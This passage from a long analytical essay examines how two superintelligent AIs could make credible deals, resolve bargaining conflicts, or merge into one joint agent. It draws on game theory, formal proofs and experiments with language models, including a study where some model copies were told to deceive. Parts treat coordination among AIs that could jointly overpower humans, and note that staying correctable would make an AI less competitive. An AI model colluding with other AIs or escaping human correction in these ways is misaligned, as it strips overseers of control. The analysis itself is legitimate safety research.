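3. By Löb's theorem, P therefore has a proof.
4. Both programs find the proof and keep the treaty.

A real program can't search forever. In 2019 the AI researcher Andrew Critch showed that the argument still works if the programs consider only proofs up to some length, such as a million characters, provided the limit is high enough. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since confirmed this in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026).

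They also proved what happens if B uses a more trusting program, which keeps the treaty unless it finds a proof that A will break it. Against A's cautious program, B's keeps the treaty and A's breaks it, so A gets 4 and B gets nothing. Swapping "keep" and "break" turns each program into the other and every proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must do opposite things. Nobody can exploit the cautious program, so it must be the one that breaks the treaty.

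Some other pairings are unresolved. A program may need to prove that its rival's search will fail, and that proof might exceed the program's own length limit.

### Cooperation by simulation

In 2019, Oesterheld proposed a program that doesn't need proofs. With a small probability, say 5 percent, it keeps the treaty without looking at the other program. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies its decision.

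If A and B both use this program, A's program usually runs B's, which usually runs A's, and so on. Each run has a 5 percent chance of being the last, so the chain ends after 20 runs on average. Without that chance, it would never end. The last run always keeps the treaty, and every earlier run copies that choice, so both sides keep the treaty.

A program that always breaks the treaty would get 4 points in 5 percent of cases and 1 point in the rest, an average of 1.15, compared with 3 for cooperating. With these payoffs, cheating would score higher only if the other program kept the treaty without looking more than two-thirds of the time.

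Oesterheld later proved that the cautious proof-based program and the simulating one also cooperate with each other. A and B could therefore cooperate even if they came from different companies and used different methods. The program that cooperates only with copies of itself doesn't cooperate with either of these programs.

A third AI would make simulation harder. As Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) explain in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, a program with two rivals has to simulate both. Even with the 5 percent chance of skipping this step, each simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the number of simulations keeps growing.

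### Other ways to commit

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* describes several ways advanced AIs could make credible promises, including letting a rival read their code, and finds potentially serious drawbacks in all of them. For example, an AI that read another's code would miss any plans the other had set in motion before making its code readable.

A and B could jointly build an **arbitrator**, a far more capable system that would read them both and report whether each means what it promises. Unlike a treaty-enforcing AI, it would not have to punish anyone. But it might need to be enormously more capable than they are. Humans have about 86 billion neurons and still can't predict a salamander's next move from a snapshot of its brain, or fully explain a worm with 302. A commenter on *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, the forum version of the essay,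 thought the worm was a poor comparison, because scientists have its wiring diagram but not the strengths of the connections, whereas A could have a complete copy of B.

Leskelä worries mainly that running the arbitrator might use more resources than the deals it makes possible are worth. If a war would destroy a quarter of what A and B are competing for, they could run a very large arbitrator and still lose less than by fighting. They may be limited more by what they can build in their first few weeks. They would also have to be sure that the arbitrator, which would be stronger than either of them, had no ambitions of its own.

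Two AIs, A and B, could come to trust each other through a third, C. If A trusts C because they share components, and C trusts B because they have worked together, C can vouch for each to the other. This works only if such links happen to exist, and it doesn't help if A and B are the only superintelligences.

**Automatic devices.** A could wire explosives into its own data centres, set to go off if its forces crossed the border. A simple device is easy for B to check, but it can't represent a complicated agreement, and A might find a way around it. It can also go off by mistake, just as unusual weather has set off warning systems and nearly caused nuclear launches.

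Cryptography allows more flexible devices, such as contracts that execute automatically on a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by people from blockchain organisations, describes methods that can prove that a particular neural network produced a given output. In 2023 these methods worked for networks the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but made them 10 to 20 times slower. Most systems in use relied instead on detecting cheating and punishing it afterwards. That fails when one act of cheating can win an enormous amount, as it could between A and B.

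B could delegate control of its border to a separate AI that cares only about keeping the border peaceful, and let A watch that AI's training. Companies do something similar when they tell a manager to stay in a market regardless of profits, which changes how the company will respond to a threat. But the delegate may be as hard for A to understand as B is, and the promise is binding only if B can't overrule the delegate.

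**Repetition and reputation.** If A and B trade every day, one that cheats loses future trade. But an AI that plans far ahead would be honest while the stakes were low, even if it meant to cheat later. Once one side can wipe out the other, it has no future dealings to protect. Another commenter replied that the AIs could use their early dealings to arrange for many small exchanges instead of a few large ones, much as B could deliver chips in daily batches.

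An AI might also value keeping its word for its own sake. B would still need evidence of this, perhaps from how A's developers trained it.

**Mutual dependence** may be the first method available, though Leskelä doesn't list it. Suppose A runs the chip factories and B runs the power stations, or neither could yet defeat humans without the other's help. Breaking the deal would then hurt whichever AI broke it, and neither would have to inspect the other's thinking.

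How long the deal lasts depends on how badly the two AIs need each other. Suppose A gets 50 units of output a month by cooperating. If it destroyed B, it would get 30 a month for two years while it learned to replace B's power stations, and 100 a month after that. It would be 480 units behind after two years, but would make that up in less than ten more months. An AI that plans for centuries would attack if it was confident of winning. If A could not run its computers without B, it would have nothing to rebuild with, and the deal would hold. Each AI therefore has a reason to become independent of the other, and to worry when the other does the same.

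### Experiments with language models

Reading a rival's code long worked better in theory than in practice. In a 2013 tournament open to programs of any kind, each program received its opponent's source code, but the top three finishers ignored it and played at random. Language models have made it much easier to read a rival's code.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right up to 88 percent of the time. It was still right 84 percent of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on strategies that involved chance.

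The researchers then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, play against each other for ten rounds. In every round after the first, each copy read its rival's previous program and then wrote a new one of its own. Each new program could also read the rival's current program while it ran. The researchers told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive when it helped.

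The deceptive programs did not score much higher than their opponents, and the study did not measure how often the programs cooperated. The researchers also modelled which type of program would spread through a population. Either the honest or the deceptive type could take over in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but programs that simply maximised their score won in a coin-collecting game.

The programs read their rivals' code most in the first round and then relied mainly on what had happened in earlier rounds. A and B could not rely on past behavior in this way if the first betrayal would end their dealings.

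*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) used nine strategies written in ordinary language. In each pairing, one strategy controlled a sum of money and could share it equally or take it all. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and decided what the one controlling the money required. It decided on sharing in 55 of the 81 pairings, or 68 percent. Two other models agreed with its decisions in 79 and 78 pairings.

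The most successful strategy shared only with strategies that would share with it. Always taking came last, just behind always sharing. The 68 percent depends on which nine strategies Glass included. When two strategies each share only if the other would, the text is equally consistent with both sharing and with both taking, and the judge chose sharing. The judge also always carried out what the document said, so no strategy could promise one thing and do another.

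*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested binding agreements that don't involve reading code. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played four games in which each player is tempted to exploit the others. The score measures how much of the gain from full cooperation they achieved.

| What the players could use | Share of the gain achieved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
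| A mediator that follows published rules | 70% |
| Binding contracts with payments | 80% |

All three devices reached 99 percent or more after a simulation in which the more successful models became more common. Reputation reached only 23 to 32 percent in the original mix of models.

Without a way to make promises binding, current models differ widely in how much they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Over four generations, OpenAI's models fell from 50.3 to 1.5 percent, while Google's rose from 8.3 to 56.8 percent. Rates that vary this much across developers and generations are a poor guide to how a superintelligence would behave.

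The results with mediators and contracts are more informative, because most of the models that used them gave self-interest as a reason. A and B would probably also see the value of binding promises. But in these experiments the researchers' software made the promises binding, and A and B would have to build a way to do this themselves.

### Would the devices arrive in time?

Clifton worries that AIs could start a destructive war before they could inspect each other, and this applies to every device that depends on inspecting a rival. A may need only a few software flaws to wreck B's data centres. In the May example, A's position collapses within four weeks, so a device that is ready in July is too late.

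Until then, A and B might be worse at trusting each other than people are. Leskelä notes that humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to social life, while two AIs from different companies may have little in common. Good early defences would give them more time, but only if neither side was pulling ahead.

B would lose more by taking time to build a more readable successor in a fast takeoff than in a slow one. Suppose B stops improving for two weeks and A does not. If ability doubles every week, A becomes four times as strong, and B's chance of winning a war falls from 50 to 20 percent. If ability doubles every six months, B's chance falls only to about 49 percent. So transparency is most dangerous to build in a fast takeoff, when A and B need it most. They could both stop at once, or build a joint successor, but each would first have to trust the other to stop.

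Neural networks would also be much harder to read than the short programs in the theorems. Even for those programs, the Lean proofs run to about 159,000 lines and took two months, with AI agents doing most of the writing. Leskelä expects that superintelligences built with today's methods could be as messy and opaque as brains. They might later redesign themselves to be simpler, but then only their successors could make binding promises.

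A would not have to understand B to simulate it. One of the forum commenters suggested that two neural networks could run copies of each other in invented situations, including some that offer a chance to betray. But B might recognise the tests. Duclaux and colleagues proved that inspection achieves nothing if each side can change what its program does without changing what the other sees. The only stable outcomes are then those of the original game, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both sides break the treaty. Tests have this weakness because B can behave well in every situation A tries and still attack in one A hasn't tried.

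Partial transparency can be enough for players that don't need to be certain. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight simple programs that had partial information about each other. Each program cooperated if it was sufficiently sure that its opponent was a type it would cooperate with. When programs had to be 50 percent sure, full cooperation became stable once the information removed 14 percent of their uncertainty about which program they faced. That threshold rose to 48 percent when they had to be 80 percent sure, and to complete transparency when they had to be certain. These clean thresholds depend on how the unresolved pairings turn out, but cooperation prevails at high transparency either way.

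In the May example, A prefers the deal to fighting only if it is at least 80 percent sure that B will keep its word. Fighting immediately is worth 0.45 to A, a lasting equal split is worth 0.5, and A can expect at most 0.25 if B breaks its promise in June. If a war would reduce each side's payoff by only half a percent of the prize, A would have to be 98 percent sure.

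## Conflicting demands, threats and the race to commit

Even if A and B could read each other's minds, agreed on who would win a war and could make unbreakable promises, they would still have to decide which promises to make. In the first bargaining example, both would rather accept any deal that gave A between 50 and 75 percent than fight. A would want 75 percent, B would want A to get only 50, and neither would have an obvious reason to give way.

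DiGiovanni's *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) contrasts the Prisoner's Dilemma with cases where two AIs want different deals. Binding promises can solve the Prisoner's Dilemma because both sides want to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. When two AIs want different deals, each is an obstacle to the deal the other wants, and becoming more capable doesn't necessarily help.

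### Two formulas for a fair split

A and B could agree to use a formula for fairness, but economists have several that give different answers. Suppose the two AIs are dividing 90 power stations, and a war would destroy every station. Each AI gets one point for every station it can use, but B has only enough hardware to use 45.

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the parties should choose the deal that maximizes the product of their gains compared with no deal. In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed giving each party the same fraction of the most it could hope to get, which is 90 points for A and 45 for B.

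| Solution | A's stations | B's stations | Product of gains | A's share of its maximum | B's share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 45 | 45 | 2,025 | 50% | 100% |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 60 | 30 | 1,800 | 67% | 67% |

If B could use all 90 stations, both formulas would give each side 45. Nash thought that removing options nobody was going to choose shouldn't change the answer, so B still gets 45 when it can't use more than that. Kalai and Smorodinsky tied each side's share to the most it could gain, so B gets less when the most it can use falls from 90 to 45. Both principles are reasonable, but A has reason to prefer the second and B the first. If A insists on 60 stations and B on 45, their demands total 105, which is 15 more than there are.

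### The race to commit

The earlier example of two drivers heading for each other is a game called Chicken. One driver can win by visibly throwing out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) argues that AIs could do something similar by binding themselves to high demands.

In the example with the 50-to-75 range, suppose each AI can either stay flexible or bind itself to a high demand, which is 70 percent of the world for A and 45 percent for B. If both stay flexible, they settle in the middle of the range. If both bind themselves, they fight. The table lists A's result first.

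| | B stays flexible | B commits to 45 |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | 62.5, 37.5 | 55, 45 |
| A commits to 70 | 70, 30 | 50, 25 |

Each AI does better by committing if it thinks the other is less than 60 percent likely to have committed. If both put that chance at 50 percent, both commit and war is certain, although neither has miscalculated.

They could try to avoid this by learning about each other before they commit, but each has a reason not to wait. Suppose A binds itself to 70 percent on 10 March, and B finds out when it finishes its takeoff on 22 March. If B cares only about what happens from then on, it will accept 30 percent, because a war is worth only 25 to it. A might not have made the demand if it had expected B to refuse. B therefore gains by binding itself to refuse low offers before it learns anything about A, and A gains by binding itself before it learns whether B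 has done so. Kokotajlo stresses that the order in which they learn about each other matters more than the date.

Each AI may also have to wait before it can check what the other has done. Each could add an escape clause that drops its demand if the other has made an incompatible one. But this would give the other AI a reason to make an incompatible demand, as DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) points out.

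Two AIs could end up at war even if both try to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that think briefly about game theory and then bind themselves to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In the power station example, each would see the other as a bully, and they would be locked into a war. Kokotajlo argues that the stakes justify much more work on preventing this outcome, but doesn't claim that it is the default.

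### Why more thought might not help

A superintelligence would presumably understand this problem. But the race rewards early commitments, so an AI might commit before it is wise enough to choose well. A and B would benefit if both thought for longer, yet each could gain by committing sooner.

One proposed solution is an *updateless* AI, which follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned what it now knows. It has less need to rush to commit and can still correct an oversight, such as a fairness formula it had never considered. But it deliberately ignores its rival's demands, because responding to them would weaken its position. DiGiovanni points out that two updateless AIs are therefore back to playing Chicken without seeing each other's moves. They may also start with different beliefs about what kind of opponent they face.

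Experience might not teach them the same approach either, because the best way to bargain depends on the opponent. If A has mostly dealt with systems that give in and B with systems that don't, they may both have learned well and still make incompatible demands.

DiGiovanni still expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because more opponents will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) now claims only that AIs might stop a small overlap between their demands from turning into a disaster by not simulating each other until they have committed. It originally argued that this method could let AIs escape the race, but within days its author added a note about a potentially fatal flaw.

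### Refusing unfair offers at random

*Ultimatum game* describes a rule Yudkowsky suggested for responding to unfair offers. In the game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other either accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100 units, B thinks 50 is fair, and A offers 40. If B always accepts such offers, A has no reason to make better ones. If B refuses everything below 50, two AIs with even slightly different ideas of fairness will end up with nothing. Under Yudkowsky's rule, B accepts with a probability just under 5/6. A gets 60 if B accepts, so it averages just under 50 and gains nothing by making an unfair offer. B averages about 33. For any offer *x* below 50, B accepts with a probability just under 50/(100 − *x*), which is about 56 percent for an offer of 10.

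The rule also punishes honest disagreement. In the power station example, A may sincerely believe that it should get 60. B would accept with a probability just under 75 percent, because 75 percent of 60 is 45. A and B would therefore go to war about a quarter of the time, even though both have reasonable ideas of fairness.

The risk is also high when the bargaining range is narrow. In the 50-to-75 example, A can get 50 from a war, so only its gain above 50 matters. If A demands 65 percent instead of 62.5, that gain rises from 12.5 to 15, so the higher demand leaves A worse off only if B refuses it more than one time in six.

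People are harsher than this. In one set of experiments, they accepted $3 out of $10 only 45 percent of the time, compared with about 71 percent under the rule. Being harsh can make sense if some other responders accept low offers too readily. If every responder accepts $3 with a probability of 70 percent, a proposer who offers it keeps $7 when it is accepted and averages $4.90, slightly less than the $5 from an even split. But if more than one responder in 14 would accept it 90 percent of the time, offering $3 becomes better than offering $5.

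The rule requires B to know how much A gains from each deal, and A to know that B will follow the rule. A must also be unable to make a second offer. If A can offer 10 first and 50 after a refusal, it gets about 72 on average.

A more basic difficulty is that B's policy depends on A adapting to it. If A has already bound itself to demanding 70 percent because it expects most rivals to give in, B's policy leads to war more than a third of the time. DiGiovanni argues that B can't count on A to adapt, since B refuses to adapt to A for fear of exploitation, and A may reason the same way.

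According to *ultimatum game*, nobody has derived the rule from a formal theory of rational choice. The rule's results are also not Pareto optimal, because some offers fail. Yudkowsky proposed it after Stuart Armstrong proved that no bargaining solution can both always be Pareto optimal and give the parties no reason to lie about their utility functions.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Even if A and B can't agree on a deal, they might agree on what to do when their demands conflict. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the way they bargain that leaves both at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022. For example, without agreeing on what is fair, the AIs could make their usual demands but honour the result of a simulated war if those demands are incompatible.

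If A wins the simulated war 60 percent of the time, a clash is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, instead of the 50 and 25 they would get from a real war. But this gives both a reason to be more stubborn. Giving in would get A only 55 and B only 30, so both would now rather clash. Each therefore has to keep bargaining as if the war would be real, and convince the other that it is doing so. In DiGiovanni's terms, the AIs need *participation independence*, which means that B's demands are the same as if A had refused to take part. To check this, A has to know what B would have done in a situation that never happened.

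In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) avoid this temptation by changing every outcome in proportion. The players write down symbolic moves, which a binding agreement turns into real actions and payments. In their version of Chicken, each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5.

| Outcome | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
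| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First player dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First player swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every difference between payoffs has halved, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. If they play the new game the way they would have played the old one, both do at least as well, and they never have to agree on who would have won. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explicitly assumes that players treat games with the same structure alike. Under this method, two players who both dare still have a real crash 5 times in 12.

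These improvements are possible because the second player has an extra option that raises the two players' total from 6 points to 8, though it would never choose that option alone. A and B can't raise their total, because every peaceful deal in their game already divides 100 percent of the world. Any improvement has to leave A's payoffs of 70 and 55 unchanged, and a proportional change that keeps those two fixed must also keep its war payoff at 50. Payments between the two AIs can't help. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that players can get around most such limits by selling an outsider a stake in the result, but two superintelligences dividing the world may not find an outsider with enough to offer.

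DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, use programs that renegotiate. If the AIs' original demands conflict, each program lists other outcomes it would accept, and the programs choose one on both lists. Under certain assumptions, each AI is willing to list enough outcomes to guarantee each side at least the lowest payoff it could get from any Pareto-optimal outcome.

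In the 70-against-45 example, that guarantees A 55 and B 30, which is what each would get by giving in. A can safely offer B 30 after a clash because B could have had 30 by giving in, so the offer gives B no reason to be stubborn. At worst, the clash now wastes 15 percent of the world instead of 25. But if A had demanded 75 and B 50, giving in would be no better than war, and the guarantee would add nothing.

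The proof assumes that the AIs choose their programs independently and that neither expects the other to punish it for being willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni has since acknowledged that the published program needs reworking, because it offers a fallback even to a rival that renegotiates more aggressively. The AIs might also insist on different safe Pareto improvements, which would recreate the original dispute. A crude early commitment could rule out all such improvements. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use these methods without being told to, but doesn't consider it overwhelmingly likely.

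### Where bargaining becomes extortion

It may seem that B should bargain with A but ignore extortion. A common test for telling the two apart is whether A would still carry out its threat if doing so could not influence B. If A won't sell B chips below some price because A needs them, that is ordinary bargaining. If A threatens to give up 2 points to wreck equipment worth 20 to B, and gains nothing from the damage itself, that is extortion.

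The Nash solution does not make this distinction, because it depends only on what each side would get without a deal. If war is worth 50 to A and 25 to B, A's share is 62.5. If A can credibly threaten a dirtier war, worth 48 to itself and 5 to B, its share rises to 71.5, even though A would rather fight the ordinary war. Nash extended his theory in 1953 to cover parties that choose their threats.

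To exclude extortion, B needs a baseline for what A would have done if it weren't trying to influence B, but several baselines are reasonable. Suppose A has been giving B free electricity and now says it will stop unless B pays. This is a threat if the baseline is last week, when the electricity was free, but an offer of service if the baseline is a world without A.

The threat of war is just as ambiguous. If B offers A 40 percent, A would rather fight, and it is being honest when it says so. If B offers 60 percent, A would rather accept, so threatening war to get 70 looks like extortion. Between those offers, whether the threat is extortion depends partly on what A was entitled to in the first place, which the two AIs dispute. They would have the same dispute over how much weight a joint agent should give each of their goals.

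It may also matter how A became stubborn. *ultimatum game* points out that nobody should reject a field's harvest because it is unfairly small. But always giving in to a robot that refuses anything less than $9 out of $10 rewards whoever built it. B would have to know whether A's stubbornness was an accident of training or a way to get concessions, and A has a reason to make a deliberate tactic look like an accident. No agreed formal definition resolves these cases.

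### Surrogate goals

B could make threats less harmful without deciding which ones count as extortion. It could give itself a *surrogate goal*, one it didn't originally care about, and hope that A would threaten that instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. The post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, compares the surrogate goal to a honeypot.

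For example, B could make itself dislike simulated clouds, a harmless target that Clifton suggests. Suppose A would lose 2 points by wrecking B's equipment and 1.9 by simulating clouds. If B gives in equally often to either threat, A will prefer to threaten B with clouds. If B refuses and A carries out the threat, B's equipment survives. If one of the AIs cared about people, it could use the same method to draw threats away from them.

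B has to get the balance right without knowing exactly how much A would lose by each threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) notes that these losses depend on factors such as A's reputation and how third parties would react, which A may know more about than B. If A would lose more by simulating clouds than B thought, A will go back to threatening the equipment. B could compensate by giving in to cloud threats more often, but this would make threatening B more profitable. A also has to believe that B really minds the clouds.

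DiGiovanni thinks surrogate goals may work only if an AI adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments. If B decides on its demands first, expecting its successor to have a surrogate goal, it may demand too much because it has little to lose if A carries out a threat.

A surrogate goal also protects B only from damage that A does to put pressure on it. If A attacks B's power stations to get the electricity, it has no reason to simulate clouds instead.

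## Merger: building one agent from two

A and B could hand everything they own to one new agent and then shut themselves down, instead of bargaining indefinitely over what each may do. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared this with the choice between trading and merging that companies face when they want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to negotiate and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because neither knows everything the other knows. A merger avoids some of this, but a bigger company loses more from managers and workers pursuing their own interests. Economists call these losses agency costs.

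Dai thought merging would suit AIs much better than it suits companies. A and B would build a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and give it all their information and property. It would have no interests of its own, so A and B would need to check it only once, during construction, whereas they would have to enforce a treaty for as long as it lasted. Dai also expected a new AI to be much easier to check than one already running. If Dai is right, any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton.

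Minds that can't build a joint successor might each rewrite themselves to serve the same combined utility function. Each would need to know that the other had really done it, and Dai suggested that a trusted third party could check. But once only two groups were left, there would be no third party, so the process might stop at two groups instead of reaching a singleton. A and B would start in that position, so they would do better to build a new agent where both can watch than to rewrite themselves in private. The negotiated surrender in *Paths to singleton* has the same weakness, because the stronger AI rewrites itself.

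### Building it step by step

Vladimir Slepnev, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, described how two AIs could do this without trusting each other:

1. They negotiate a design for the joint agent.
2. They build it in a place that both of them monitor.
3. They gradually transfer all their resources to it.
4. Both original AIs shut down.

Slepnev argued that neither AI has to prove it is trustworthy, because they can arrange the merger so that any deviation helps the other side. Suppose A has 60 units of military strength and B has 40. Under the simplest contest success function, in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total strength, A would win a war 60 percent of the time. They design the joint agent to side with whichever of them keeps to the plan. After each has handed over half its strength, the joint agent has 50 units, A has 30 and B has 20. If A breaks off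 now, it faces 70 units with 30, and its chance of winning is 30 percent. If B breaks off instead, its chance is 20 percent, down from 40. Both chances keep falling as the transfer continues, so each side has less to gain by stopping.

In the last step, each AI could wait for the other to shut down first, but one that stayed on would have nothing left to fight with if it really had handed over everything. Hidden weapons or copies would be a bigger problem, so Dai's single check has to cover each side's territory as well as the new agent's code.

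### Values handshakes

Scott Alexander called this kind of merger a values handshake on his blog, Slate Star Codex. In *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips meets an alien AI that wants thumbtacks. If both know that the paperclip AI would win a war 60 percent of the time, they can replace themselves with a single AI that makes paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. Alexander had used the term earlier in a short story, *The Demiurge's Older Brother* (2017, a repost), in which two AIs can adopt the average of their values. Both usually gain from this because few value systems are exact opposites.

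Alexander thought this better than giving each AI half the universe, partly because a merged AI would present a united front to any third party. It could also put every resource to its best use without trading. For example, 100 sites might suit A's proofs and another 100 might suit B's ratings, with each AI getting two points from a site that suits it and one from any other. If each AI takes half of each kind, each gets 150 points. A merged AI that puts every site to its best use gets 200 points for A's goal and 200 for B's. A border that gave each AI the sites that suit it would achieve the same if A and B already knew which sites were which, so merging helps most with whatever they discover later.

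Dai returned to the subject in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), partly in response to Hanson. Hanson had hoped that AIs would keep the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people's property, so that humans could live on their savings like retirees in a foreign country. Dai replied that AIs that can merge don't need laws between them.

Dai also considers a variant in which B is corrigible, meaning that it lets people shut it down or change it. B apparently couldn't merge with an AI that people can't correct, because the joint agent would either let people correct it or not. If merging is a large advantage, keeping an AI under human control would therefore make it less competitive.

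### Harsanyi's theorem

A and B still have to decide what the joint agent should maximise. The economist John Harsanyi published the best-known answer in 1955. *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about building an AI that serves all of humanity, gives a version with three assumptions. For two AIs, they are:

- A, B and the joint agent all maximise expected utility.
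- If A and B both prefer one option to another, so does the joint agent.
- There is at least one pair of options that A and B rank the same way.

It follows that the joint agent must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities:

*w* × (A's utility) + (1 − *w*) × (B's utility)

Harsanyi's original condition was slightly different. It required the group to be indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. Harsanyi used the theorem as one of his main arguments for utilitarian ethics (d'Aspremont and Mongin, 2018, *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*). A and B can ignore the ethics, because they only want an agent that never makes a choice they both dislike.

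According to *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, the joint agent surprisingly has to use a plain sum of the two utilities and not, for example, a sum of their logarithms. Maximising the expected product of the utilities would favour equality, but it can make the agent choose an option that both AIs like less. Suppose that dividing a set of power stations wastes a fifth of their output. An even split gives each AI 40 points, while giving one AI everything is worth 100 to it and nothing to the other. Both would rather toss a coin for everything, which is worth 50 to each on average. But the expected product is 40 × 40 = 1,600 for the split and zero for the coin toss, because one side always ends up with nothing, so the agent would choose the split.

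The theorem does not determine *w*, so the dispute over fairness becomes a dispute over the weights. The weights also depend on the units. If A counted its proofs in thousands, its utility numbers would be a thousand times smaller, and it would need a thousand times the weight to have the same influence. Measuring each AI's utility on a scale from 0 (no resources) to 100 (all resources) avoids this problem.

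### Why a weight of 40 percent can be worth nothing

Weighting each AI's goal by its chance of winning a war can leave the weaker AI with nothing, though it seems a natural choice. Suppose A would win 60 percent of the time, so A's goal gets a weight of 60 percent and B's gets 40. If both AIs always get twice as much from twice the resources, each percent of the world's resources adds 0.6 to the joint agent's total if it goes to A's goal and only 0.4 if it goes to B's, so the joint agent gives everything to A's goal.

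| How the joint agent uses its resources | A's utility | B's utility | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything for A's goal | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| 60 percent for A's goal, 40 for B's | 60 | 40 | 52 |
| Everything for B's goal | 0 | 100 | 40 |

The joint agent therefore makes only proofs. B would have done better to fight, even with a poor chance of winning. Weights of 51 and 49 also lead to nothing but proofs, and with equal weights the joint agent doesn't care how it divides the resources, because every division scores 50. So no choice of weights reliably produces Alexander's 60-40 mix.

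The trap arises when utility rises in a straight line with resources. If each AI's utility is instead the square root of its resources, weights of 60 and 40 give A's goal about 69 percent of the resources. If it is the logarithm, A's goal gets exactly 60 percent. In both cases, B values its first few power stations so highly that the joint agent always leaves some resources for B's goal.

Differences between resources also help, but only up to a point. With the 200 sites, weights of 60 and 40 still give each AI the sites that suit it, because a site that suits B adds 0.8 to the weighted total if it goes to B's goal and 0.6 if it goes to A's. This holds up to weights of 66 and 34, but at 67 and 33 every site goes to A's goal.

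Even equal weights could be risky, because one technical discovery after the merger could decide which of the two goals survived. If the joint agent found a way to prove theorems with 1 percent fewer resources, and the resources needed for ratings did not fall, it would put everything into proofs.

### Drawing lots for the weights

Slepnev's remedy is for the two agents to bargain over the odds of different weights and then draw the actual weights at random. If A and B agree on 60-40, the joint agent has a 60 percent chance of serving only A's goal and a 40 percent chance of serving only B's. Before the draw, this is worth 60 to A and 40 to B, just as a 60-40 split would be. After the draw, the joint agent has fixed weights and behaves like any other expected-utility maximiser.

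The draw can include a compromise as one of its outcomes. With the 200 sites, equal weights give each AI 200 points, and a large enough weight for A gives it all 300 points and B none. If A and B agree that A should average 220 points and B 160, they can hold a draw with an 80 percent chance of equal weights and a 20 percent chance of the large weight for A.

A commenter on *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* showed why the randomness has to come from outside the joint agent's preferences. One AI gets 1 point if at least 90 percent of the universe becomes paperclips, and the other gets 1 point if at least 90 percent becomes staples. If they fight, each has a 30 percent chance of success. A joint agent that leaves neither AI worse off than fighting would has to prefer a fair coin toss between the two outcomes to either outcome for certain. No expected-utility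 maximiser can have that preference, because the expected utility of the coin toss is the average of the two outcomes' utilities, which is never higher than both.

The commenter accepted that a coin toss would solve this but found it unsatisfying, because the two AIs do all the choosing themselves and the resulting joint agent doesn't really represent their shared preferences. The AIs would have little reason to mind, since each gets the odds it bargained for.

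They would care more about whether the loser accepted the result. Powell's objection to settling wars by lottery was that the loser still has its weapons. A merger can avoid this if the draw takes place after A and B have handed over their resources and shut down, because neither is left to object. They would have to build the joint agent so that it could not skip the draw. To stop either side from rigging the result, each could commit to a secret random number beforehand, and the joint agent could use the sum.

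*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) suggests another approach, which is to curve the utility functions very slightly. For instance, the joint agent could raise each AI's share of the resources to the power of 0.99 before adding them up. Weights of about 50.1 and 49.9 then produce a 60-40 split. But A and B would have to set the weights extremely precisely, because at 51 and 49, A's goal would get 98 percent of the resources.

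### When A and B disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that A and B agree on how likely everything is. If they don't, fixed weights are not enough. Critch proved that a Pareto-optimal joint agent must judge each AI's goal by that AI's own beliefs, and must multiply each AI's weight by the probability the AI had assigned to what the joint agent has since observed.

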